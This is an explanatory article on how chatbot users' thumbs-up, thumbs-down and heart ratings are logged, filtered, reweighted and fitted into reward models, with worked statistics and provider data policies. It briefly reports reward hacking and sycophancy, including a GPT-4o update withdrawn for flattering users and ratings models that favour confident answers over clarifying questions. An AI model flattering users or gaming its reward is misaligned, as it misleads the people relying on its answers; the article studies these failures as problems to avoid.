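# How thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from chatbot users become training signal

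## What a rating click records and where it can enter training

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI let people react to a reply with a rating click, which is a single tap on a thumbs up, a thumbs down or, in some apps, a heart. The companies log these clicks, and some train later models on them. Users give their ratings for free and on questions they really ask, whereas paid judges are expensive and their taste may differ from that of users. But a click is very limited evidence, and much of the engineering around it tries to make up for what it leaves out.

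### One click in the log

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how much notice she has to give before she moves out. The chatbot replies that one month is enough and drafts a polite letter to her landlord. She taps the thumbs up. For training, the event consists of five fields: the conversation so far, the reply, the version of the model that wrote it, the click, and the time of the click.

Providers keep more than the rated reply. According to OpenAI's help page *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation around a click, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar practice for Claude. Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, along with any custom styles and preferences, and unlinks it from the user's ID before using it. For business customers, it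 also stores the model settings. These help pages don't mention the model version or the time of the click, but engineers need the version to know which model's replies users liked, and the time to keep the newest conversations back for testing.

The tenant's log entry contains no second reply to the same question, so nobody can tell from it whether she would have preferred a different answer. It also doesn't record why she gave the thumbs up. She may have liked the letter, the tone, or the news that one month's notice would do. The outcome is missing too, so the entry will still show a thumbs up if she learns from her landlord weeks later that her lease requires three months' notice.

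Providers can learn the reason for a rating by asking the user. BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta put on a public website in August 2022, followed a thumbs down with a short menu of complaints, such as "off topic" or "nonsensical". The outcome is harder to learn. Anthropic, for example, does not combine feedback with the user's other conversations, so a complaint the tenant typed into a new chat a month later would stay separate from her thumbs up.

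Most replies get no click. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that BlenderBot 3's users liked about 2.3% of its messages and disliked about 2.2%. Meta AI's users gave a heart to roughly one message in a thousand, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Because users rate so few replies, a missing rating doesn't mean that the user found the reply mediocre.

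Still, clicks carry information about quality, and thumbs down carry more of it than thumbs up. Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers judge samples of BlenderBot 3's messages, with three workers to a message, and took the majority vote. The workers rated 89.7% of the liked messages as good, only slightly more than the 82.5% of unrated messages. They rated as good only 38.4% of the messages that users had marked as off topic and 53.2% of those marked as nonsensical. Overall, they rated about half of the disliked messages as good. Some of the users who disliked those messages were probably testing or teasing the chatbot, but in other cases the crowdworkers may have been wrong, since only the user knew what she wanted.

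### How post-training works

A chatbot starts out as a base model, a network that has learned to predict the next piece of text from an enormous amount of web text. It continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Post-training is the later training that changes this behavior. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A large base model answers George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. A model of the same size that has been through post-training names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

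Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Engineers collect prompts with good answers, written by people or other models, and train the model to reproduce those answers one token at a time.

Imitation is limited to answers that someone has already written. To grade new ones, engineers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a single score. It replaces a human judge, who could never grade so many replies. In reinforcement learning, the chat model, which engineers call the policy at this stage, writes several replies to a prompt, and the reward model scores them. An update then makes the high-scoring replies more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set this pattern in 2022, used about 33,000 prompts for its reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, according to Lambert.

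The reward model is only an approximation, so a policy that chases its scores for long enough will come upon replies that score well without being good. This is reward hacking. The standard brake on it is the KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a fixed earlier copy of the policy, the reference model. With the penalty, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) \,\right] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

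Here x is the prompt with the conversation so far, y is a reply that the policy writes, and r is the reward model's score. The second term is the average, over the policy's own replies, of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), and β sets its weight. If training has made a flattering reply ten times as likely as it was under the reference model, the penalty for each use of that reply is β times the natural logarithm of ten, or about 2.3β. The change raises the objective only if the reply outscores the alternatives by roughly that much. The penalty depends only on distance from the reference model, so it slows a shift towards better answers just as much as a shift towards flattery.

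Since InstructGPT, training recipes have added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a maths problem or runs the code. Some laboratories also train ten or more specialist models and merge their skills into one. Human judgement is still needed for qualities no program can check, such as tone, clarity, or whether advice was useful. Rating clicks can be used in that part of training, usually alongside other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the things the company considers when choosing reward signals. The weights on those signals shape the resulting model.

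### Paired preferences and unpaired ratings

Reward models traditionally learn from paired preferences. A paid annotator, working from detailed instructions, sees two replies to the same prompt and marks which is better, often on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Training usually records only which reply won. The data is expensive, and Lambert puts the cost of a smaller contract with a data vendor at around $500,000. A win also means only that the annotator judged one reply better than the other, and both may be wrong.

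A rating click gives an unpaired rating, a good or bad label on one reply with nothing beside it. The mathematics shows what is lost. The usual loss for paired data, which takes its name from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where y_c is the chosen reply, y_r the rejected one, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Both scores share the same x. If something about the conversation adds the same amount to both, such as a cheerful user or an easy question, the subtraction removes it, and the reward model can only lower its loss by finding a difference between the replies.

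An unpaired rating doesn't allow this subtraction. A user in a good mood may give a thumbs up to almost anything, and after a long conversation it is unclear whether the click reflects the last reply, an earlier one or a topic that happened to go well. Han and colleagues describe this as a problem of credit assignment. In *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on Meta's social chatbots, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that the ratio of positive to negative labels differed widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model can therefore predict clicks from the type of conversation while giving little weight to the quality of the reply.

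The user has one advantage over the annotator because she had a real need and knows what it was. But she is also judging answers to her own question, and she brings her beliefs and hopes to that judgment. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, of whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies, since this may encourage sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. A company can have one annotator write a prompt and another judge the replies, but it cannot separate these roles when users rate replies to their own prompts.

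Either paid annotators or ordinary users can compare pairs of replies or rate single ones. ChatGPT has at times collected paired preferences from users by showing them two replies and asking which they prefer, and a company can pay annotators to score single replies.

### Routes from the click to the model

A provider that has a log of clicks can use it in these ways:

- Keep the logged replies that users liked, and fine-tune the policy to imitate them.
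- Fit a ratings model, which is a reward model that predicts whether a user would click a given reaction. Then have the policy write several new replies to each prompt and fine-tune it on the ones that score best (rejection sampling).
- Use the ratings model's score as a reward in reinforcement learning, normally alongside other rewards.
- Skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the good and bad labels, with a method such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO).
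- Leave the weights alone and use the click rate as a metric for comparing versions of the model.

These uses optimize for the ratings to very different degrees. Imitation and rejection sampling only select from replies that a model already produces. Reinforcement learning keeps adjusting the policy towards whatever scores higher, so it is much more likely to find replies that the ratings model scores wrongly. Nie and colleagues used a thumbs-up model to help rank candidates for rejection sampling but judged it unsuitable as a direct reward. OpenAI included thumbs data among the rewards for an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days because the model had become sycophantic.

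The last use in the list, A/B testing, is the mildest. A provider assigns users at random to different model versions and compares how they behave, and OpenAI counts thumbs up and thumbs down among the metrics it watches. But if the version with more thumbs up ships, clicks have shaped the product without any training on them. If a company also uses clicks as a reward, the test becomes less informative, because a model trained to earn thumbs up should do well on that metric whether or not it has improved.

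### Satisfaction while reading, success afterwards

Immediate satisfaction is how good a reply seems to the user while she is reading it. Task success is whether the reply served her purpose once she acted on it. The two are nearly the same for a joke or a bedtime story. They can differ when the user cannot check the reply on sight and the consequences arrive later, as with the tenant, who wanted to leave without owing extra rent. The reply satisfied her at once, but it may cost her two months' rent if the lease requires three months' notice.

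A better reply would have asked her to look up the notice clause in her lease. That reply is less pleasant to get because it leaves her with work to do and no letter, and some evidence suggests that users reward such replies less. Nie and colleagues observed that people often give no thumbs up to an early clarifying question but give one to the concrete answer at the end. As a result, the model they had fitted to thumbs favoured wordy replies over clarifying questions. Their users were chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, mostly for company and entertainment, so this is only indirect evidence about advice on leases. But the mechanism doesn't seem to depend on the setting, because users click as they read the reply, when a confident wrong answer can look exactly like a confident right one.

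### Early history

Researchers were training chatbots on feedback from conversations before ChatGPT, at first without rating buttons. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a "self-feeding" chatbot that estimated from the wording of people's messages whether they were satisfied, with crowdworkers standing in for users. If a person seemed satisfied, their next message became a new example for the chatbot to imitate; if not, the chatbot apologized and asked what it should have said. When the chatbot started with 20,000 ordinary training examples, the additional data raised its accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7% on a test of picking the right reply out of twenty. Meta then released BlenderBot 3 to the general public, and Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, planned to retrain it in large successive batches rather than live during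 conversations. Its successor, BlenderBot 3x, learned from the public's thumbs ratings and from crowdworkers' labels, and crowdworkers rated 94.4% of its replies good, against 85.3% for the original. At about the same time, the chatbot company Chai was using star ratings. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes A/B tests in which a reward model that predicted three or more stars lengthened the average conversation by about 10%, while one that predicted the full four stars made no clear difference. Avoiding bad replies apparently helped more than aiming for perfect ones. Direct preference optimization, also from 2023, removed the separate reward model from preference training but still needed pairs of replies to compare. KTO dropped that requirement in 2024, so a provider could then train a policy on individual thumbs ratings.

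## Building a training set from the click log

Before training on a click log, engineers must choose which reaction to learn from, how to treat replies nobody rated, how to rebalance the rare clicks, and which conversations to exclude. All of these choices affect the ratings model, and a test set built the same way won't reveal a bad one.

### Which reaction to learn from

Meta AI's users could leave a heart, a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Han and colleagues wanted a reaction that was common enough to train on, easy to read as approval or disapproval, and associated with whether users stay. They tested the association with a logistic regression, which estimated how the odds that a user was still active 8 to 14 days after her first day varied with the reactions she had left. The regression controlled for other factors, such as how many prompts she sent on the first day and how often she asked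 for an image. Hearts had the strongest positive association with staying, thumbs up had a weaker one, and thumbs down had a negative one. The team chose hearts, partly because of this result and partly because users tended to give them to encouraging, positive replies.

The regression doesn't show that more hearts would cause users to return. Someone who already enjoys talking to a chatbot is more likely to leave hearts and more likely to come back next week, whatever the replies are like. The two named controls measure how much a user did on the first day, but not why the user came or how freely they use emojis. Hearts also cluster in what Han and colleagues call AI bonding, in recommendations and in personal writing, and people who want company may return more often than people who want a recipe. An A/B test could settle this by comparing retention between users of a model trained to earn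 hearts and users of one that wasn't. Han and colleagues ran such a test, but they report its effect on hearts and leave retention to future work.

A second team at Meta, Nie and colleagues, chose differently for their social chatbots. They tried five signals: hearts, thumbs up, thumbs down, written feedback, and whether the user sent another message within ten minutes. They kept only thumbs up and the ten-minute signal, which had performed most consistently. Both also correlated highly with a reward model trained on paid annotators' preferences. This suggests the two signals aren't mostly noise, but also that they add little to the annotators' data.

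Neither team chose its signal by checking whether the liked replies were correct or had helped anyone. A training set built only from hearts also leaves out thumbs down, which were a better indicator of quality than thumbs up on BlenderBot 3.

### What an unrated reply means

Whichever reaction a team picks, most replies won't have it. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, rated about 200 of 36,000 replies, or 0.6%. That is several times Meta AI's rate for hearts, but well below the roughly 4.5% of messages that BlenderBot 3's users liked or disliked. Engineers can count the unrated replies as negatives, treat their labels as missing, or drop them.

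Han and colleagues labeled every reply with a heart 1 and counted every other reply as a negative, labeled 0. The ratings model learned to predict the probability of a heart. This is a sensible target for forecasting hearts, but as a measure of satisfaction it mixes up how many readers liked a reply with how readily those readers click.

Suppose reply A satisfies 80% of its readers, and 1% of those satisfied readers click thumbs-up. Reply B satisfies 60%, but 3% of its satisfied readers click thumbs-up, perhaps because it ends warmly. Thumbs-up clicks then come from 0.8% of A's readers and 1.8% of B's. A model trained on these labels will score B more than twice as high as A, although B satisfied a smaller share of its readers.

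Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write this as a product. An observed positive click Y equals Y* × T, where Y* is 1 if the user liked the reply and T is 1 if she was disposed to act on her opinion. Their running example is copying a reply. People often copy a good factual answer into a document, but they rarely copy anything from a casual chat, however much they enjoyed it. An unrated reply can therefore come from a user who liked it and didn't act, one who disliked it and didn't act, or one who would have clicked on something better. If p is the probability that she liked the reply and t the probability that she acts, then

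$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{no click}) = \frac{p\,(1-t)}{1-pt}$$

For reply A, p is 0.8 and t is 0.01, so the probability that a reader who didn't click was satisfied is 79.8%, compared with 80% before looking at the log. At ordinary click rates, the lack of a click is almost no evidence of dislike. If half of the satisfied readers clicked, the figure would fall to 67%, and counting unrated replies as negatives would make more sense. Satisfied users also have a reason to stay silent, since they already have what they came for. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that only 1.25% of user messages in the conversation logs they studied gave positive feedback, which they explain by noting that satisfied users often just end the conversation.

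Wang and colleagues treat unrated replies as unlabeled instead of counting them as negatives. Their method, ImplicitRM, trains one predictor for p and another for t. It uses both to estimate the probability of each of the three possible explanations for an unrated reply, then updates the predictors with those probabilities as labels and repeats. They tested it by replacing the known labels in public data sets with simulated clicks. On UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts and replies with quality scores from GPT-4, ImplicitRM explained 52% of the variation in the true labels, compared with about 15% for a model that counted unrated replies as negatives. The gap narrowed as a larger share of satisfied users clicked.

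It is unclear how well this would work on a real log, because the lowest rate at which satisfied users clicked in these simulations was 10%, far above what chatbots get. A more basic problem is that the log can be used to estimate only the product pt. If 80% of readers like a reply and 1% of those click, its click rate is the same as that of a reply that 40% like and 2% of those click on. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if the estimated shares of the groups are right, but clicks alone can't confirm that they are.

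Dropping the unrated replies is simpler, but it works only if users can also give negative ratings. With hearts alone, Meta would have had only positive examples left. Dropping unrated replies also doesn't remove the bias. If 2% of each reply's dissatisfied readers press thumbs down, reply A gets 0.8% thumbs up and 0.4% thumbs down, so 67% of its ratings are positive. Reply B gets 1.8% and 0.8%, or 69% positive, so it is still ahead, though by a smaller margin.

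### Estimating who clicks

Statisticians call labels "missing not at random" when the chance that a label is missing depends on what it would have been. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated how much this can bias an estimate of overall satisfaction. They took replies from UltraFeedback and counted a score of 7 or more out of 10 as satisfied, which made the true rate 62.5%. Their simulated users were more likely to click when dissatisfied, up to ten times as likely in some topics, so only 26% of the resulting ratings were positive.

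Weighting each topic by its share of traffic raised the estimate to only 36%, because dissatisfied users were overrepresented within the topics too. The error in the raw average grew with the difference in how often the two groups clicked, from 2.5 percentage points when they clicked equally often to 43 when one group could click up to thirty times as often as the other.

Morandi and Viswanathan got close to the truth only by giving their model outside information. For each topic, the log has counts of total ratings and positive ratings, but these depend on three unknowns: the share of users who are satisfied, the rate at which satisfied users click, and the rate at which dissatisfied users click. Given rough guesses for the two click rates, the model estimated that 55% of users were satisfied, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%.

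Morandi and Viswanathan think an operator can get these guesses from any feedback dashboard, which seems too optimistic. A dashboard shows thumbs per reply, and the operator would need to know how many users were satisfied to convert that into thumbs per satisfied user. The test also favoured the guess, because the simulation drew satisfied users' click rates from between 2% and 12%, and the guess was centred on 7%, the middle of that range.

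Real ratings don't show whether satisfied or dissatisfied users are more likely to click. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, reports that 75.7% of sampled ratings were thumbs up in October 2024 and 73.4% in November. A share of about 75% fits three different cases equally well. If 90% of all replies satisfied their readers, dissatisfied users must have been three times as likely to click as satisfied ones. If 75% did, the two groups were equally likely to click, and if 60% did, dissatisfied users were half as likely.

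A provider can ask a random sample of users whether a reply satisfied them, or have judges rate a random sample of unrated replies, as Xu and colleagues did for BlenderBot 3. Many users will ignore the question, and judges don't know what the user needed. But even a few thousand such labels would show whether a high score means that people liked a reply or only that they tend to click on replies of that kind.

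### Rare clicks and resampling

At Meta AI's natural rate, a million examples would contain about 1,000 hearts, so a model could be right 99.9% of the time by never predicting one. Han and colleagues therefore oversampled examples with hearts, which made up 100,000, or 10%, of the million examples in their training set.

This makes the model's probabilities far too high for live traffic. The correction is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In live traffic the odds of a heart are 0.001/0.999, or about 0.001. In the training set they are 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111. Resampling has multiplied the odds by 111, so a model that fits the training set well will overstate them by the same factor. If p is the model's output, the probability in live traffic is

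$$p_{\text{live}} = \frac{p}{p + 111\,(1-p)}$$

An output of 30% thus means about 0.38%. Engineers can get the same result by subtracting the natural logarithm of 111, about 4.7, from the raw score before converting it to a probability.

The correction matters whenever someone reads the output as a probability. If an engineer wants to flag replies with at least a 1% chance of a heart, she needs a cutoff of about 53% on the uncorrected output. The correction also matters when scores are added up to predict the total number of hearts. On a fixed set of prompts, Han and colleagues' baseline model had an average score of 0.022, while users gave hearts to about 0.1% of its replies in the live test, so the uncorrected scores would predict about 22 times as many hearts as users gave. Adding the score to other rewards also requires care, because the correction changes how much a given improvement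 counts.

The correction doesn't affect how replies to the same prompt rank, because it never changes which of two outputs is larger.

Comparing models by their average scores can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose one model scores 30% on each of two prompts, and another scores 5% and 50%. The first has the higher average, 30% against 27.5%. After correction the second is ahead, with 0.47% against 0.38%, because nearly all of its expected hearts come from the reply that scored 50%. Such reversals may be uncommon in practice, since Han and colleagues compared models by average score and found that the averages closely tracked the rates at which live users gave hearts.

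The factor of 111 is also correct only if the engineers sampled at random within both the hearted and the unhearted replies. If they took extra hearted replies from role-play, for instance, role-play needs its own factor.

### One reply or the whole conversation

Han and colleagues assigned each click to the reply it was attached to, though the user may have been reacting to the conversation as a whole. Each training example contained up to ten turns of history, the user's latest prompt, the reply, and a label of 1 if the reply had a heart and 0 if it didn't.

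Suppose the chatbot had first asked the tenant which country she lives in, then told her how much notice to give, and finally drafted the letter. If she taps the thumbs up under the letter, this scheme makes the letter a positive example and the other two replies negative ones, although the letter depended on both. Engineers could instead label every reply in the conversation positive, which would reward the useful question but also any mistakes. Or they could leave the unrated replies in a rated conversation out of the training set, which loses some data but avoids labelling replies negative when they may have contributed to the thumbs up.

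Earlier turns cause problems even when the click is about the last reply. Nie and colleagues found that their models of user signals relied too much on how satisfied the user had sounded earlier in the conversation. If a user wrote "you're amazing" two messages ago, such a model will predict a thumbs up almost regardless of the next reply. One way to check for this is to train a second model on the history alone. If it predicts clicks nearly as well, most of the signal comes from the history, and the ratings model has learned little about replies. Hearts that users leave to say goodbye add to the problem.

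The choice of unit also changes the click rate, and therefore the factor for undoing the resampling. Cider Chat's roughly 200 ratings came from about 120 conversations, so users rated 0.6% of replies but left ratings in 2% of conversations.

### Removing private, unsafe and malicious data

Nie and colleagues first filter their traffic for privacy and safety, using both rules and models to find identifying details and keep them from annotators and out of training runs. They then remove near-duplicate prompts and apply quotas. For example, no single AI character may supply more than 3% of the conversations. Without this cap, the fans of one popular character could strongly influence how every other character talks. At least 10% of the samples must also come from the first turn of a conversation.

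Unsafe requests are harder to deal with because the user's feedback may be misleading. A user who asks for something dangerous and gets a proper refusal is unlikely to leave a heart. Han and colleagues noticed that their ratings model sometimes gave valid refusals low scores for this reason. Removing such examples with a lightweight safety classifier reduced the bias only marginally. They ended up keeping the adversarial examples, with no major filtering, and relied on a separate safety reward during reinforcement learning to counter the bias.

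The paper doesn't explain why filtering helped so little. It's probably because the bias comes from treating every unrated reply as a negative, rather than from a few bad clicks. Ordinary refusals throughout the log then count as negatives, including refusals of requests that no safety classifier would flag. Removing every refusal wouldn't solve this either, because the ratings model would then have to extrapolate from other replies to score refusals.

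Users can also click dishonestly, as a joke or to push the model in some direction. Capping how many ratings each account can contribute would limit the damage. But providers often unlink ratings from accounts to protect privacy, so they need to apply the cap first.

### What providers keep and train on

The providers' own policies determine which conversations are available in the first place, and feedback often overrides the user's usual settings.

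At OpenAI, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down overrides a user's opt-out from training, though the company says it reduces the amount of personal information in its training data. It doesn't train on business customers' data by default, but API customers can choose to share data, for instance by giving feedback in the Playground, its web page for trying out models.

Anthropic likewise doesn't train on business customers' conversations by default but may do so after a thumbs up or down. The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can switch the rating buttons off. The five-year storage period for feedback began with a policy update in autumn 2025, according to Anthropic's *Summary of changes to our Privacy Policy*. On both consumer and business plans, Anthropic leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless it was copied into the chat. This is good for privacy but can leave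 training examples incomplete. If Claude summarized a contract from the user's Drive and got a thumbs up, the stored conversation may contain the summary without the contract, in which case nobody can check the summary against it.

For the Gemini app, a setting called Keep Activity controls whether Google saves a user's chats and uses them to improve its AI models. With the setting off, Google normally keeps chats for 72 hours and doesn't train on them. But if the user submits feedback, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploads and data from connected apps, and uses them to improve its products and machine-learning technologies. Specially trained teams review the material, and Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the account. On Gemini Notebook, a research tool, Google doesn't use content to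 train its foundation models directly unless the user gives feedback. However, in *What happens when you send feedback*, Google promises customers of its Workspace office suite that it won't train on their content even if they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

These rules affect the statistics as well as privacy. A user who has opted out of training still contributes the conversations she rates, but not the ones she leaves unrated. If engineers count unrated replies as negatives, the positives come from all users but the negatives come only from those who allow training. The same happens with business customers whose data can't be used for training until someone clicks a rating.

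Different storage periods can cause a similar mismatch over time. Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones, which is why *Who's in Charge?* used them to study trends. If a training set combines several years of rated replies with a few recent weeks of unrated ones, a ratings model can predict clicks partly from the writing style of older Claude models. Engineers can avoid both problems by drawing the rated and unrated replies from the same months and only from users who allow training on all their chats, but this discards some of their rarest data.

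## Fitting a reward model to thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels

A ratings model is trained on the finished training set and can then score any reply, including replies that no user has rated. Fitting one is routine for a machine learning team, but the model can learn to predict clicks well mainly from the conversation, while learning little about what makes one reply better than another.

### From a conversation to a score

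The reward model's input is a single text containing the conversation so far, the user's latest message and the reply. Engineers start from an existing language model. They replace its last layer, which normally gives a probability for every possible next token, with a classification head, a small layer that outputs one number for the whole text. Han and colleagues built their heart model this way from Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters. Nie and colleagues tried models of user signals with 8 and 70 billion parameters and mostly used the smaller size, which fitted the data well enough. *KARMA* (2026) describes a model with only one billion parameters that predicts whether Reddit users will reward a comment. Its training set had about 360,000 examples, and all the experiments took 20 hours of GPU time in total.

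The output r(x,y) is the model's estimate of the log-odds of a thumbs up, and the function σ converts it into a probability p. Training minimizes the binary cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\, s\log p + (1-s)\log(1-p) \,\big], \qquad p = \sigma\big(r(x,y)\big)$$

where s is 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for a thumbs down. Suppose the model gives the tenant's reply a 70% chance of a thumbs up. If she clicks thumbs up, the loss is 0.36, and if she clicks thumbs down, it is 1.20. The update pushes r in proportion to s − p, so upwards by 0.3 in the first case and downwards by 0.7 in the second. Over many similar examples these pushes cancel out once p equals the share that got a thumbs up.

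Either the log-odds r or the probability p can serve as the reward. Both rank replies in the same order, so they pick the same best reply out of several, but they weight improvements differently. Raising the chance of a thumbs up from 50% to 60% adds 0.10 to the probability and 0.41 to the log-odds. Raising it from 95% to 99% adds only 0.04 to the probability but 1.65 to the log-odds. Training on log-odds therefore rewards a policy more for improving replies that nearly everyone already likes. An advantage of log-odds is that undoing the resampling of rare clicks only subtracts a constant from every score, which leaves these differences unchanged.

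The same approach works with more than two levels of feedback. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses the messages that people wrote after a reply, taken from a public collection of chatbot conversations. A language model sorted these messages into levels, and the team kept 186,000 replies with one of four labels, from explicit rejection (level 1) to explicit satisfaction (level 4). The reward model estimates the probabilities that the feedback is above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. The reward is the expected level, which equals 1 plus the sum of these probabilities.

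### What cancels in a pair

The score can be split into two parts:

$$r(x,y) = b(x) + q(x,y)$$

The reward is the sum of b, which depends only on the conversation, and q, which depends on how well the reply suits it. With paired preferences, the Bradley-Terry loss subtracts one reply's reward from the other's, so b cancels and the model can lower its loss only by improving q. Cross-entropy on a single label uses the whole sum. If storytelling gets more thumbs up than coding help, the model can lower its loss by raising b for all storytelling conversations, without learning what makes a story good.

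This doesn't make cross-entropy useless for ranking replies. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, proved that it puts a ceiling on the pairwise loss. For a liked reply with score r₁ and a disliked one with score r₂,

$$-\log\sigma(r_1 - r_2) \;<\; -\log\sigma(r_1) \;-\; \log\big(1-\sigma(r_2)\big)$$

The right-hand side is the cross-entropy for the two replies, which equals the logarithm of (1 + e^(−r₁))(1 + e^(r₂)). This product expands to 1 + e^(r₂−r₁), whose logarithm is the left-hand side, plus two positive terms. Reducing the cross-entropy therefore lowers an upper bound on the pairwise loss.

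The proof assumes that the liked and disliked replies come from the same prompts. If every prompt has one liked and one disliked reply, b can't help predict the label, because it depends only on the prompt. Its best value is then zero, which is the same as guessing. In a click log, however, nearly every prompt appears once, with one label. Jung and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that writes well and codes badly. Its thumbs up come mostly from writing prompts and its thumbs down mostly from coding prompts, so b becomes a good predictor of the label.

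*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) also defends classifiers. It argues that a reward model only needs to rank replies correctly, and it found classifiers effective in experiments covering more than 12,000 training runs. But its labels came from pairwise comparisons, each with a winner and a loser. When both replies answer the same prompt, the prompt cannot predict the label, so such comparisons are the favourable case for cross-entropy.

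They also recommend comparing replies to different prompts, because such replies tend to differ more in quality, so annotators should make fewer mistakes. The argument depends on annotators judging all replies on one scale and erring less when the difference is large. Users who click thumbs have no common scale, so a higher click rate for jokes than for tax advice may only mean that people in the mood for jokes click more.

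Bradley-Terry models have the opposite weakness. As Lambert explains, only differences in score affect their loss, so the overall level of the scores can vary arbitrarily between prompts. Nie and colleagues encountered this problem when they used low average scores to find difficult prompts. Their preference model gave systematically lower scores to longer conversations, and the selection contained four times too many role-play and romantic prompts. They switched to selecting prompts whose replies varied most in score, because b(x) shifts the scores of all replies to a prompt equally and doesn't affect their spread.

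### An AUROC of 0.74 from the type of conversation alone

The usual measure for a classifier like this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC suits click data because it doesn't depend on the proportion of positives, which resampling changes.

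Suppose users rated 100 of a chatbot's stories and 100 of its coding replies, giving a thumbs up to 90 of the stories and 50 of the coding replies. A model that receives only the type of conversation will predict a 90% chance of a thumbs up for every story and a 50% chance for every coding reply.

The log has 140 liked replies and 60 disliked ones, which makes 8,400 pairs of a liked and a disliked reply. In 4,500 pairs, the liked reply is a story and the disliked one is a coding reply, and the model ranks these correctly. In 500 pairs the reverse is true, and the model ranks them incorrectly. The other 3,400 pairs contain replies of the same type, so they are ties, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is (4,500 + 1,700) / 8,400, or about 0.74. The average loss also looks better, at 0.51 compared with 0.61 for a model that predicts the overall rate of 70% for every reply.

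But this model gives two replies to the same prompt the same score, so it can't help a policy improve. A team that chose its reward model by AUROC could also discard a better one. For example, a model that ignored the type of conversation but ranked a liked reply above a disliked one 65% of the time would have an AUROC of only 0.65.

With more types of conversation, the measure depends even less on comparisons between similar replies. In the example, 40% of the comparisons are within one type. With twenty equally common types, that share would be at most 5%, and almost no comparisons would be between replies to the same prompt.

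### Testing whether the model can rank replies

The easiest improvement is to compute the AUROC separately within each type of conversation, which needs no new data. The model in the example would then get 0.5 for both stories and coding. But a type such as coding help still contains easy and hard questions, and a model can do fairly well by telling them apart.

A stricter test uses pairs of replies to the same prompt. People judge which reply in each pair is better, and engineers count how often the ratings model agrees. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time, and a model can't beat that using only information about the prompt, because both replies share the same prompt.

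The labels for this test have to be cleaner than those for training. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair in a sample of user traffic and trained several preference models on the results. When they tested on one randomly chosen annotator's label per pair, training seemed to have almost no effect. Accuracy went from 59.0% to between 58.9% and 60.2%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, it rose from 66.8% to about 71%. These pairs are probably easier than average, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating how often a model is right.

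Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy a model loses by training on unpaired labels. They took a public Anthropic dataset of paired preferences, randomly kept one reply from each pair, and labelled it 1 if it was the preferred reply and 0 if not. A classifier trained on these single replies was about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two replies than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the full pairs. The gap narrowed with more data and became marginal beyond 100,000 samples.

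This is encouraging, but the experiment leaves out the main problem with click logs, which is that some kinds of prompt get far more thumbs up than others. Han and colleagues kept the winner or the loser at random, so every prompt had an even chance of a positive label, and learning b would not have improved the model's predictions. The experiment shows that a classifier doesn't need to see both replies side by side, but not how well it learns when the rate of thumbs up varies by prompt.

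WildReward trained reward models on labels from real conversations. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, a test in which superficial style often favours the wrong reply, its larger model picked the better reply 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On RewardBench, another set of pairs, it did worse than seven of the eight. So real users' labels on individual replies can teach a model to rank replies to the same prompt. However, these labels came from written messages, many of which pointed out a particular mistake, and a bare thumbs down carries less information.

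Peng and colleagues also report a higher AUROC than the conventional models on 948 held-out replies from many conversations. This result is weaker evidence because the conventional models were not trained to compare scores across prompts, and a model could improve its score on this test by learning to predict which prompts tend to annoy users.

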